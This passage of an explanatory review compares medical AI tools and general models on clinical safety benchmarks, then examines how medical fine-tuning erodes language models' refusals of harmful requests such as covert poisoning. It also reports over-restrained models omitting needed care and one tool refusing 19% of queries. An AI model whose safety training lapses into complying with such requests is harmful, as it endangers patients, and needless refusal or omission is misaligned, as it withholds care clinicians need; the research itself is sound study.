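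LiSA also had the highest severity-weighted F1, at 86.15%, and all four tools outperformed the best general models. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models that Doximity Ask outperformed. The tools therefore beat the frontier models of mid-2026, which is more impressive than beating older or smaller models.

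The ranking of the tools is less certain than their lead as a group. With only 100 underlying cases, a severe-harm rate of 2.9% is about three cases. If a system failed badly in three of 100 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 1% to 8.5%. The altered copies make each system's average on these cases more precise, but they don't show how it would do on others.

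More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The pattern was similar in the December version, where the top models did better than the poor ones largely because they less often left out diagnostic tests and patient advice whose omission could cause severe harm. On NOHARM, missing fewer dangers therefore often means recommending the test that would reveal a serious disease, or telling the patient which symptoms mean they should return.

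NOHARM does not require a system to explain the danger, so a model could receive full credit for recommending the right test because it is routine, without recognizing what the test might reveal. The result for that patient is the same, but the score is then weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unusual danger for which no routine step exists.

### Doctors who used AI

The July study also included a randomized experiment with 101 US-licensed generalist physicians. Those with AI assistance wrote better management plans than those with conventional resources, but they often left out the AI's valuable recommendations and scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and the AI's own.

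A tool's advantage in spotting dangers may therefore shrink by the time a doctor acts on its answer. A long, complete answer helps only if the doctor picks out the one item that matters, and NOHARM's main ranking scores answers before any doctor reads them. The doctors in the experiment also contributed something the AI lacked, since adding their work improved on the AI alone.

In a smaller comparison for the December version, ten internists each handled ten cases from a subset of 30. They could use internet search and reference works but not AI. Their plans were less safe than the best model's and less complete than the average model's.

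### Why the December 2025 version found no clear lead

The first version of the NOHARM study covered 31 models, including two retrieval tools. The researchers approached seven companies that sold such tools, but only AMBOSS and Glass Health had suitable access for outside software and agreed to take part. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) gives overall scores of 62.3% for AMBOSS's LiSA 1.0, 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.0% for Glass Health 4.0 and 58.3% for GPT-5. LiSA's lead over the best general models could have been due to chance, and Glass Health scored below one of them. AMBOSS's *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* reported the ranking correctly, but the result gave hospitals little reason to prefer LiSA.

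The two versions use different scores, so LiSA's rise from 62.3% to 86.15% does not measure an improvement.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 altered copies |
| Retrieval tools | LiSA 1.0, Glass Health 4.0 | LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health |
| Main score | Harmonic mean of safety, completeness and restraint | Severity-weighted F1 |
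| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 8, 24 |
| LiSA's score | 62.3% | 86.15% |
| Highest rate of potential severe harm | 22.2% of cases | 24.6% of cases |
| Share of omissions | 76.6% of harmful errors | More than 80% of severe errors |

News coverage has mixed up these figures. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, covers the July results but gives the December figure of 76.6% for omissions. The article also describes all 1,100 items as real cases.

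December's overall score had three parts. For safety, the researchers added up the weights of the errors in each case, up to a maximum of 25, and calculated

safety = 1 − (total weight of errors ÷ 25)

One moderate and two mild errors thus gave a score of 1 − 7/25 = 0.72, while a single severe error gave zero. The score could not fall below zero, so a plan with three severe errors scored the same as a plan with one. Completeness was the share of cases in which a system recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. A plan with nine of ten such actions counted as incomplete. Restraint was the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate rather than of uncertain value, so suggesting extra tests of doubtful use lowered the score even if the tests were harmless.

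More restrained models tended to be less complete (correlation −0.69). OpenAI's models tended to be restrained and had lower completeness and safety. Gemini 3 Pro, then the newest frontier model in the test, was also restrained, with middling safety and the lowest completeness of any model outside OpenAI's. Across 176 single models and combinations of models, safety was highest at an intermediate level of restraint, since a model will omit necessary steps if it recommends very little and include harmful ones if it recommends nearly everything.

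This helps explain how a cautious-looking model can be dangerous. Short, careful advice contains few false statements, so a doctor who checks each sentence may find nothing wrong even when the advice leaves out a necessary test.

The scoring change could explain some of the difference between the versions, since December's formula based a third of the overall score on restraint. But the July version also included newer models and two more tools, and Wu and colleagues changed the prompts. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed to the tools' lead.

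### Other benchmarks as predictors of safety

In the December version, safety correlated only moderately with scores on general AI benchmarks and medical knowledge tests (0.61 to 0.64), so each of these scores accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Newer models, larger models and models that reason at length before answering were not reliably safer. A buyer therefore cannot infer much about a model's omissions from its exam score or release date.

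### How much depends on the prompt

For the December version, the researchers ran each model with two sets of instructions and averaged the results. One told the model to maximize benefit and minimize harm. The other told it to avoid harm at all costs and limit itself to five recommendations unless more were necessary. With less restrained instructions, GPT-5, which had been leaving out too much, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already recommending freely, became less safe.

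The averaging affects the comparison with July because half of each single model's December result came from instructions that discouraged long plans. The median case had far more than five actions to consider, so a system that normally gives thorough advice had less opportunity to give it.

In the July version, general models improved when a prompt asked for complete recommendations, which suggests that at least part of their disadvantage came from their instructions rather than from missing medical knowledge. A hospital that writes good instructions for a general model might therefore reduce the difference. But a doctor who types a question into an ordinary chatbot will usually not write such instructions, so the specialized tools' lead without special prompting is the relevant result for that doctor.

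Longer answers have an advantage on a test where most errors are omissions, because each additional suggestion might be the one that was missing. The researchers checked this by asking for concise answers and comparing the F1 scores with and without a penalty for length. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Length alone therefore does not seem to determine the ranking when every system is asked to be brief. The check is weaker evidence about answers written without that request, which can differ much more in length.

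### Retrieval, instructions or specialist weights

The tools that led in July use retrieval, so their lead is not evidence for fine-tuned specialized models such as MedGemma. Retrieval could plausibly reduce omissions, because a guideline for a suspected condition often lists the tests to order and the warning signs to mention, and a model that retrieves it can work through the list. But the model must first suspect the right condition, as in the adrenal case. This is easier in NOHARM than in ordinary practice, because the doctor's question already describes the problem and a specialist has confirmed that the description is sufficient.

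But the tools do more than search. Phull says Doximity Ask retrieves from a daily updated index of publications and guidelines, breaks complex cases into steps, and uses medical calculators and structured drug information. Practicing physicians also review its answers, and the company uses their edits to improve later ones. Any of these features could help prevent omissions, and the physicians' feedback is closer to specialist training than to retrieval.

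Developers cannot tell from the July ranking alone which part of the tools they should copy. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test the same model on the same cases with and without the library, and with and without the product's instructions.

### What the test leaves out

The cases are written questions from outpatient care, usually puzzling but not urgent. They do not show how the same systems would perform in an emergency department or intensive care unit, where a correct action can come too late. They also contain no scans or photographs, where MedGemma gained most.

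Specialists at Stanford could read the patient's chart before replying, but the tested systems could not, so the researchers added details to some cases to make them answerable. Reviewers made small changes to the case or its recommended answer in 61% of cases. The added details make the test fairer to the systems, but they also remove the difficult task of finding the relevant facts in a long record.

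The scoring also treats most actions as independent. It allows for alternatives, such as two equally good antibiotics, but treatment decisions can depend on one another in more complicated ways, as when two drugs are each reasonable alone but dangerous together. The physicians' ratings reflect practice at academic medical centers, where tests and specialists may be easier to reach than in a rural clinic.

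Using language models as judges adds another uncertainty. A strict judge may record an omission when a plan implies an action but does not state it, even though a human specialist might understand the plan. This would inflate the share of omissions and penalize systems that write briefly. Some strictness is still appropriate, because a patient cannot safely rely on the reader to supply a missing instruction.

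The list of possible actions came partly from general-purpose models, which could affect the comparison in either direction. The list may omit good actions that only a retrieval tool would suggest, so those actions would earn no credit. But it may also include more of the harmful suggestions typical of general models, because the researchers asked those models for bad options too.

### The disputed repeat test and rival claims to first place

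OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to Doximity's score. He told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow "AIs with perfect memories" to ask for repeat tests. He also pointed out that the study had not been through peer review and said he suspected it would not pass.

A system may score better on a repeat test because it stored the cases, because its developer changed it in response to the first result, or by chance. For the December version, Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the medical tools for access that retained no data, and told them nothing about the benchmark's content beyond technical formats. That precaution addresses the concern about stored cases if the July test also followed it, but it doesn't rule out chance. The researchers also paid to use every system and took no money from the organizations they tested.

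Even without Doximity's result, three other retrieval tools rank ahead of the best general models. OpenEvidence's objection therefore affects the order among the vendors much more than the comparison between retrieval tools and general models. OpenEvidence was one of those three tools and has a commercial interest in the ranking.

The vendors also disagree about who won. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) announced Doximity's success on July 15, and its web address included a claim of first place overall for safety. On July 28, AMBOSS claimed first place for LiSA, with the highest F1 and the lowest rate of severe errors. Lazarus reported the next day that Doximity Ask had ranked first. By October 19, Phull's post for Doximity mentioned only frontier models in its title, no longer OpenEvidence, and gave no scores.

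Doximity's and AMBOSS's claims cannot both be right on the same measure and the same results, but they may refer to different measures, or to results from before and after a correction. AMBOSS's claim is easier to assess because it includes numbers, and its 2.9% matches the low end of the range for severe harm in the July results. Eric Topol, the cardiologist whom Lazarus quotes on the need to bring omissions close to zero, co-chairs Doximity's physician review program.

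### Newer systems

Developers can submit new systems to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which lets the ranking keep up with new releases. According to ARISE, a developer provides a connection to its system, automated software runs the cases, and the benchmark team reviews the results before publishing them. A vendor may therefore submit a configuration that differs from the product doctors use, such as one that spends longer on each answer. The rules allow up to 300 seconds per case, which is longer than a doctor is likely to wait between appointments.

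In November 2026, Medscape, a medical information company, reported strong performance on the revised benchmark in a press release carried by PMLiVE, *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*. Medscape's system was not among the four tools ranked in the July paper, so that ranking no longer covers all the products doctors might compare.

OpenEvidence has also changed since the July test, so the version tested may be out of date. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company introduced three new models for clinicians in September and that its Darwin model answered every MedQA question correctly. That score is a poor guide to how Darwin would rank on NOHARM, because safety was only loosely related to medical knowledge in the December results.

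## Why did another large study rank general models first?

On June 12, 2026, a month before the revised NOHARM results, Nature Medicine published a study with the opposite ranking, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, compared two retrieval tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on all three tests, but the number of harmful answers did not differ significantly between the systems, and the study had little power to detect differences in rare, dangerous errors. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that many people online treated the higher scores as a clear victory for general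 models.

### The three tests

The first test used 500 MedQA exam questions. The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' criteria for a good answer. The third used a sample of 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care.

Twelve US physicians rated the answers to these 100 queries without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and separately flagged harmful content and invented information. As a baseline, the team also included Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary that appears with ordinary search results.

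The team added the physicians' ratings only during peer review. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the December 2025 version of the study, had only the first two tests and used older general models. The table combines that version's scores with the physicians' ratings of the newer models. Those ratings appear in the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the anonymous referees' reports and the team's replies.

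| System | MedQA, December 2025 | HealthBench, December 2025 | Physicians' ratings, February 2026 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5, then 5.2) | 96.2% | 97.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini (3 Pro, then 3.1 Pro) | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3.62 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6) | 91.4% | 87.7% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

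For the journal version, the team ran the newer general models on MedQA and HealthBench in February 2026. It had collected the tools' answers between September and November 2025, so the published results on these two tests compare the general models with versions of the tools from three to five months earlier. Only the physicians' test used answers from the same month for every system.

That test is also the most relevant to clinical work. All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above both tools overall, and the tools did about as well as Google's free summary. The physicians agreed much less about individual answers, although their scores usually differed by no more than one point.

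OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The blogger galsapir (2026), in *what did they actually measure?*, makes a similar point using the study's own statistics. The systems differed more consistently in clarity (about 0.29) than in correctness (about 0.14), on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference between systems and 1 means the same ranking on every query. The general models' lead thus came more from giving answers that were easier to read than from being right more often.

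However, the team reported that the general models also led on safety. On the physicians' scale, the highest safety score was for answers that volunteered warning signs, contraindications and advice on when to seek urgent help. This is some evidence that the general models were better at raising hazards, though a physician who finds an answer clear may also rate it as safer.

### What 100 queries can show about rare harms

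The physicians' flags for harmful content did not differ significantly between the six systems (P = 0.55), and neither did their flags for invented information (P = 0.42). A P value of 0.55 means that if all the systems were equally likely to be flagged, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time, but the systems may still have differed in safety.

Suppose a system answered 99 queries and none of the answers was harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁹⁹. The highest rate that still gives such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

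p = 1 − 0.05^(1/99) ≈ 0.030

A system that gives harmful answers to 3% of queries would therefore have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing the test without giving one. At that rate, a doctor who asks ten questions a day would get about three harmful answers in two working weeks. A study would need roughly 770 queries per system to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a 3% rate and a 1% rate.

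There may have been as few as two flags for harmful content. The team compared the six systems using Cochran's Q, a test for comparing several systems on the same questions, and obtained 4.00. Two systems receiving one flag each, on different questions, would give that value. Some larger sets of flags would too, so the result does not establish the actual number.

Physicians also disagreed about which answers were harmful. Their agreement score of 0.86 implies that two physicians who rated the same answer gave different verdicts about 7% of the time. That much disagreement would make a difference of two or three percentage points between systems hard to detect, even with more queries.

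Refusals also make the systems harder to compare. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the three general models refused between 1% and 3%. The team excluded refusals from the harm count, so UpToDate's result is based on 81 answers. By the same calculation, zero harmful answers among 81 would be consistent with a true harm rate of up to 3.6%. As galsapir notes, the statistical comparisons between pairs of systems used only the 74 queries that all six answered.

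A refusal contains no harmful recommendation, but no warning either. If UpToDate tended to refuse the riskier queries, leaving those queries out would make it look safer than it was. This would matter less if it mostly refused requests outside its purpose, such as writing a letter.

When a referee asked for a breakdown of the errors in the second round of review, the team sorted 101 notes that physicians had written about low-scoring answers. It counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information for OpenEvidence, 8 for Google AI Overview, 4 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 3 for UpToDate and 2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result for OpenEvidence is the opposite of what NOHARM found.

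The counts are only suggestive. Physicians did not have to write notes, and several notes could concern the same answer. A note was counted if it accompanied a low score on any dimension, so OpenEvidence's poor clarity scores gave physicians more occasions to mention other faults. The team chose its categories after reading the notes and did not treat the breakdown as a formal result.

### What peer review changed

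One of the two referees found fundamental flaws in the first version. OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 was the only judge of the answers, and its GPT-5 came first. The referee argued that models from the same developer could share a style that the judge would reward, especially on subjective matters such as communication. The first version also included no check by physicians.

The team added the physicians' test and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But these were the three general models the team was testing, so the referee objected again and asked it to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary.

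The referee had good reason to distrust the panel. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) later compared the judgments of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 with those of human specialists on the same pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. The three models' rankings as a panel had almost no correlation with the specialists' (−0.07 on average), although the models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best.

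Another objection was that the team had typed every question into the tools' websites but had reached the general models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly. A website may add hidden instructions or shorten an answer. The team replied that the tools had no public API. When the referee suggested giving the answers the same length or format, the team declined because length and layout are part of what a doctor receives.

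The same referee thought two tools and three general models were too few to support conclusions about whole categories, and the team removed its grouped comparisons. In the two that concerned hazards, the tools as a group had done worse on MedQA questions about health-system practice, which include patient safety, and on HealthBench prompts about emergency referrals. The published article's title still compares the two categories.

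Both public question sets could also have been in the general models' training data. The physicians' test avoids this problem because the NYU queries had never been public. The other referee pointed out that frequent updates favor general models on public tests. The referee also asked the team to discuss the December version of NOHARM, in which a medical tool had narrowly come first. The team added a sentence acknowledging that tests of knowledge and communication may not fully measure clinical risk.

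### The vendors' objections

OpenEvidence asked Nature Medicine to retract the study. According to Spichak, the company claimed the NYU researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for API access to build a competing medical AI, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence declined. The team had submitted the study on December 1, 2025, more than six months before publication. Oermann said the researchers stood by their results and had made the required disclosures.

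The December version disclosed that Oermann consults for Google, whose model received the physicians' highest average rating. Several of NOHARM's authors also disclosed consulting for Google, but their benchmark placed Google's best model below the retrieval tools. Financial ties to Google therefore don't predict how well its models do in a study.

OpenEvidence's scientific objections largely repeated the referees'. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's example of a HealthBench answer that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. A missing header has little to do with patient safety, so the example supports the company's complaint about HealthBench. But OpenEvidence has used public exam questions to promote its own products. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer in July that the company would not provide access for multiple-choice benchmarks, and in September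 the company announced the perfect MedQA score that Bruce reported.

UpToDate objected that the test had no rigorous standard for a correct answer and that outsiders could not reproduce it. The team published its rating scale and sample questions but not the full set of queries. One sample asked for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. Galsapir argues that doctors don't use a reference tool for this kind of task, and that the study ignored citations, which are a main reason to use such a tool. This objection is fair against a general ranking of the tools but weaker on safety, because leaving a warning sign off such a list can be dangerous.

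### A counter-study with OpenEvidence's queries

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Less than two weeks later, Feng and colleagues published results that favored the company's tool. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 queries that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence and 187 questions from HealthBench. The study recruited 149 physicians to judge the answers. For each question, a physician from the relevant specialty saw answers from two unnamed systems and chose the better one on five dimensions.

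The researchers scored each system by its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its lead was smaller but still clear among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account.

The choice of dimensions probably helped OpenEvidence. The study did not rate clarity, on which the tool had done worst at NYU, and two of its five dimensions concerned sources and checking, which a tool with a library should do well on. The study did not measure harm either. Completeness comes closest to measuring dangerous omissions, and OpenEvidence scored 30.9 on it, but that lead depended partly on length. The score was 54.6 when OpenEvidence's answer was the longer of the two and 12.1 when it was the shorter.

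OpenEvidence supplied the queries, helped plan the data collection, sent the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% completed the survey. But the researchers had no affiliation with the company, and Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so their result is easier to check than NYU's.

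### Explaining the opposite rankings

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| | NYU study | NOHARM, July 2026 | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health | OpenEvidence |
| Questions | Exams, HealthBench, queries to a hospital's GPT | Consultations with specialists | Queries to OpenEvidence, HealthBench |
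| Access to tools | Website | API | API |
| Test dates for tools | September to November 2025, February 2026 | May to June 2026 | June 2026 |
| What counted | Correct exam answers and quality of advice | Harmful and omitted actions, weighted by severity | Preference between two answers |
| Ranked first | General models | Retrieval tools | OpenEvidence |

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different products. UpToDate was not in NOHARM, and three of NOHARM's four tools were not in the NYU study, so the results for those tools cannot conflict. But OpenEvidence was in both studies, and it scored below the general models in one and above them in the other.

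Prompts do not explain the reversal either. Wu and colleagues tested the systems with no extra instructions, with a request for a complete answer in about 200 words, and with a request for one in about 500 words. The general models did better with these requests, but the four tools as a group outperformed the four best general models in all three conditions.

The use of AI judges is also unlikely to explain the different results. In the NYU study, general models still led when physicians did the rating. NOHARM used Google's Gemini models as judges, and the specialized tools came first even though any bias in the judges should have favored Google's systems.

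Differences in scoring explain more. NOHARM gives no credit for clarity and heavily penalizes leaving out an important test or warning. The NYU physicians rated each answer without a list of necessary actions, and a reader can easily miss an omission in a clear and confident answer. A general model's readable answer that lacks one safety step could therefore win at NYU and lose on NOHARM.

The two studies also differed in how likely they were to detect danger. NOHARM has only 100 underlying cases, but in 37% of them recommending nothing could cause severe harm. Palmer reports severe-error rates of 2.9% to 5.4% for the four tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. If the systems in the NYU study had given harmful answers at the closest of these rates, 5.4% and 8.9%, the team would have expected about five from one system and nine from the other. Chance could easily produce that difference.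 The NYU harm flags are therefore compatible with NOHARM's result but don't support it.

Differences in scoring cannot explain all of the disagreement, however. The NYU physicians' notes recorded more safety-critical omissions for OpenEvidence than for any general model, while on NOHARM OpenEvidence had fewer severe errors, most of which are omissions. The kind of question may have contributed to this difference. Oermann told Palmer that NYU clinicians tended to send GPT short queries, whereas the OpenEvidence queries in the study by Feng and colleagues were far longer. Doctors may also choose a tool according to the task, which would favor GPT on queries from a GPT service and OpenEvidence on queries from OpenEvidence, but NOHARM's consultations came from neither service.

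But OpenEvidence also beat the general models on HealthBench questions when specialists compared the answers, with an accuracy score of 14.1. It had been well behind in NYU's test, which used questions from the same collection. The source of the questions therefore changes the size of the gap but doesn't seem enough to reverse it.

The remaining possible explanations are how the products were accessed and which versions were tested. OpenEvidence scored below the general models in all the NYU tests, which used its website before March 2026. It scored above them in both studies that used its API from May onward, across three sources of questions. Wu and colleagues have more direct evidence because they tested several clinical products both ways. They entered NOHARM's 100 original cases by hand in April and May, then used APIs in May and June. With the same prompt, every product that had both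 results scored lower when the cases were entered by hand.

Systems may have scored higher in the later tests because websites produce worse answers than APIs, or because the companies had improved their products since the earlier ones. According to Palmer, the NOHARM researchers gave each company its manual results, and on June 16 they published sample cases and their grading rubric. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that any system had memorized the published cases and found none. Their check would not detect whether a company had made its answers more thorough in general, but that would be a real improvement for patients rather than cheating.

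General models also changed between the studies, for example from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and 5.6. Version changes alone could therefore explain the different rankings only if OpenEvidence improved faster than the general models did. This is possible, but OpenEvidence does not publish version numbers, and no study has compared its February and June versions on the same questions.

The rankings most likely differ because the studies scored answers differently and either accessed OpenEvidence differently or used different versions of it. The choice of questions probably affected the size of the gap. NOHARM deserves more weight on missed dangers because its researchers designed it to count them and its cases gave the systems enough opportunities to fail. But most doctors use a website or an app instead of an API, so the tools' lead in everyday use may be smaller than the July results suggest.

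## Does medical fine-tuning make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests?

The studies of retrieval tools tested advice on legitimate medical questions. Most general-purpose models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Retrieval does not change a model's weights, so it leaves that training in place, but fine-tuning can undo it. In most of the matched pairs tested, the medical model refused less often than the general one. The drop in refusals ranged from a few percentage points to more than half of all answers, but one medical model was much safer than its base model.

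### Medical models in 2024

Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *MedSafetyBench*, the first benchmark of harmful medical requests. They used GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2 to write 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. The requests involve violations such as harming patients, hiding medical errors and breaching confidentiality. GPT-3.5 graded each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

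Six medical models had average compliance scores between 1.90 and 2.98 on the medical requests that GPT-4 had written, and between 1.78 and 3.78 on 330 general harmful requests about subjects such as fraud and malware. General models with safety training complied less. The medical models were built from versions of Llama and Llama 2 that had no safety training, so medical training had few refusals to remove. The result shows that their developers released them without adding safety training.

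Medical models needed few training examples to become less likely to comply with harmful requests. Han and colleagues trained three medical models on 900 harmful medical requests paired with refusals, on 900 general ones, or on both sets together. All the resulting models complied less often, and the combined set worked best. Some of the improvement could have come from familiarity with the medical test requests, because the researchers made the training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection. But training on general refusals also reduced compliance with medical requests, which familiarity cannot explain. The models' scores on four collections of medical questions stayed about the same.

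### Before and after medical training

Later studies compared medical models with general models that had safety training. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced MEDHARM, a set of 1,100 high-risk queries in ten equal categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to pregnant women. A version of GPT-5 judged whether each answer contained any unsafe content and whether it gave instructions concrete enough to follow. Its judgments about unsafe content matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200 answers.

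Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries (about 18). UltraMedical, the medical version that Keng and Sun tested on jargon, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% (about 673). Mistakes by the judge cannot explain a gap that large. Another medical version of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to 4.8%, so medical fine-tuning can leave most refusals intact.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese on 2,345 three-turn conversations based on the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The team compared II-Medical, a medical model, with the general Qwen3 model of the same size that it was built from. The medical model scored lower at both sizes, by 1.10 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1.55 at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter medical model also scored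 below the 8-billion-parameter general model, although larger models in the same series were usually safer.

Human annotators checked the automated scoring in *JMedEthicBench* by scoring 327 of the answers themselves. Their scores differed from the automated ones by 1.51 points on average, which is more than the gap at 8 billion parameters. But each model's score is an average over about 7,000 answers, so random errors largely cancel out. Scoring errors could produce the gap only if the automated scoring were consistently biased against the medical models' way of writing.

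*MedRiskEval* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added 466 questions from the patient's point of view, where a careless answer could do harm but a flat refusal is usually unnecessary. The study's first version, *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (2025), gives results for two families of medical models on these questions and on the GPT-4 half of *MedSafetyBench*, which takes the clinician's point of view. The harmfulness scale runs from 1 to 5, and the researchers count a score of 2 as safe.

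The table collects the pairs. Higher scores are safer in *JMedEthicBench*, and lower scores are safer in the other two.

| General model | Medical version | Measure | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | MEDHARM, unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | MEDHARM, unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, no safety training | JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | MEDHARM, unsafe answers | 52.6% | 62.7% |
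| Llama-3.1-8B, no safety training | Aloe-Beta-8B | MEDHARM, unsafe answers | 59.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | *JMedEthicBench*, safety | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B | *JMedEthicBench*, safety | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MediPhi-Instruct | *MedRiskEval*, clinicians' requests | 1.46 | 1.99 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Med42-8B | *MedRiskEval*, clinicians' requests | 1.57 | 1.82 |
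| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Med42-8B | *MedRiskEval*, patients' questions | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Corbeil and colleagues argue that the increases on clinicians' requests are minor because both medical models still average below 2. But a low average can hide full compliance with some requests. A model would average 2 if every answer scored 2, or if it fully refused three quarters of the requests and fully complied with the rest. The averages alone do not show which is closer to the truth. The Med42 pair may also be less well matched than it looks, since Li and colleagues list plain Llama-3-8B as Med42's base model.

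Li and colleagues also conclude that medical fine-tuning makes harmful answers more specific, but their overall figures give little support for this. About 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained usable instructions, compared with 81% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both general models. UltraMedical gave far more usable instructions in total because it gave far more unsafe answers.

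All the models in these pairs are open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters. The loss in *JMedEthicBench* was greater at the larger of the two sizes, so there is no sign yet that size protects against it, but two sizes are too few to predict what would happen to a frontier model. On MEDHARM, GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the queries, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok-4.3 to 8.7%, but the researchers had no medical versions of these models to compare. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), a study of models controlling a medical robot, likewise found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning.

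### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

The training examples do not have to be malicious for this to happen. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are not overtly harmful. The usual training objective makes this easier to understand. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for one example is

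loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂) + … + log P(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the words, or pieces of words, in the example answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to each one, given the question and the answer so far. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that answer.

The training loss does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. If the training data contains no refusals, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing. A medical dataset may contain tens of thousands of questions, nearly all with direct, helpful answers. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer directly whenever a question looks medical, including questions about poisoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the medical models in *JMedEthicBench* may have lost their safety training, much as specialists can lose general skills, or may have become too closely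 fitted to a narrow set of tasks. They did not test either explanation.

Fine-tuning itself may be part of the cause, since models with no medical specialization also became less safe after it. Li and colleagues tested two general models that other developers had fine-tuned further on general instructions. Unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 4.5% in the Llama version and from 20.7% to 26.9% in the Qwen version. The milder medical version of Llama had almost the same increase as the general one, from 1.6% to 4.8%. Ordinary further training may therefore explain a small loss of safety. UltraMedical's loss was about 20 times as large, so something specific to its training must have mattered as well.

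One way to protect the refusals is to put them into the loss. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, trained on a mixture of safety-oriented and ordinary medical examples, with

total loss = ρ × (average loss on safety examples) + (1 − ρ) × (average loss on medical examples)

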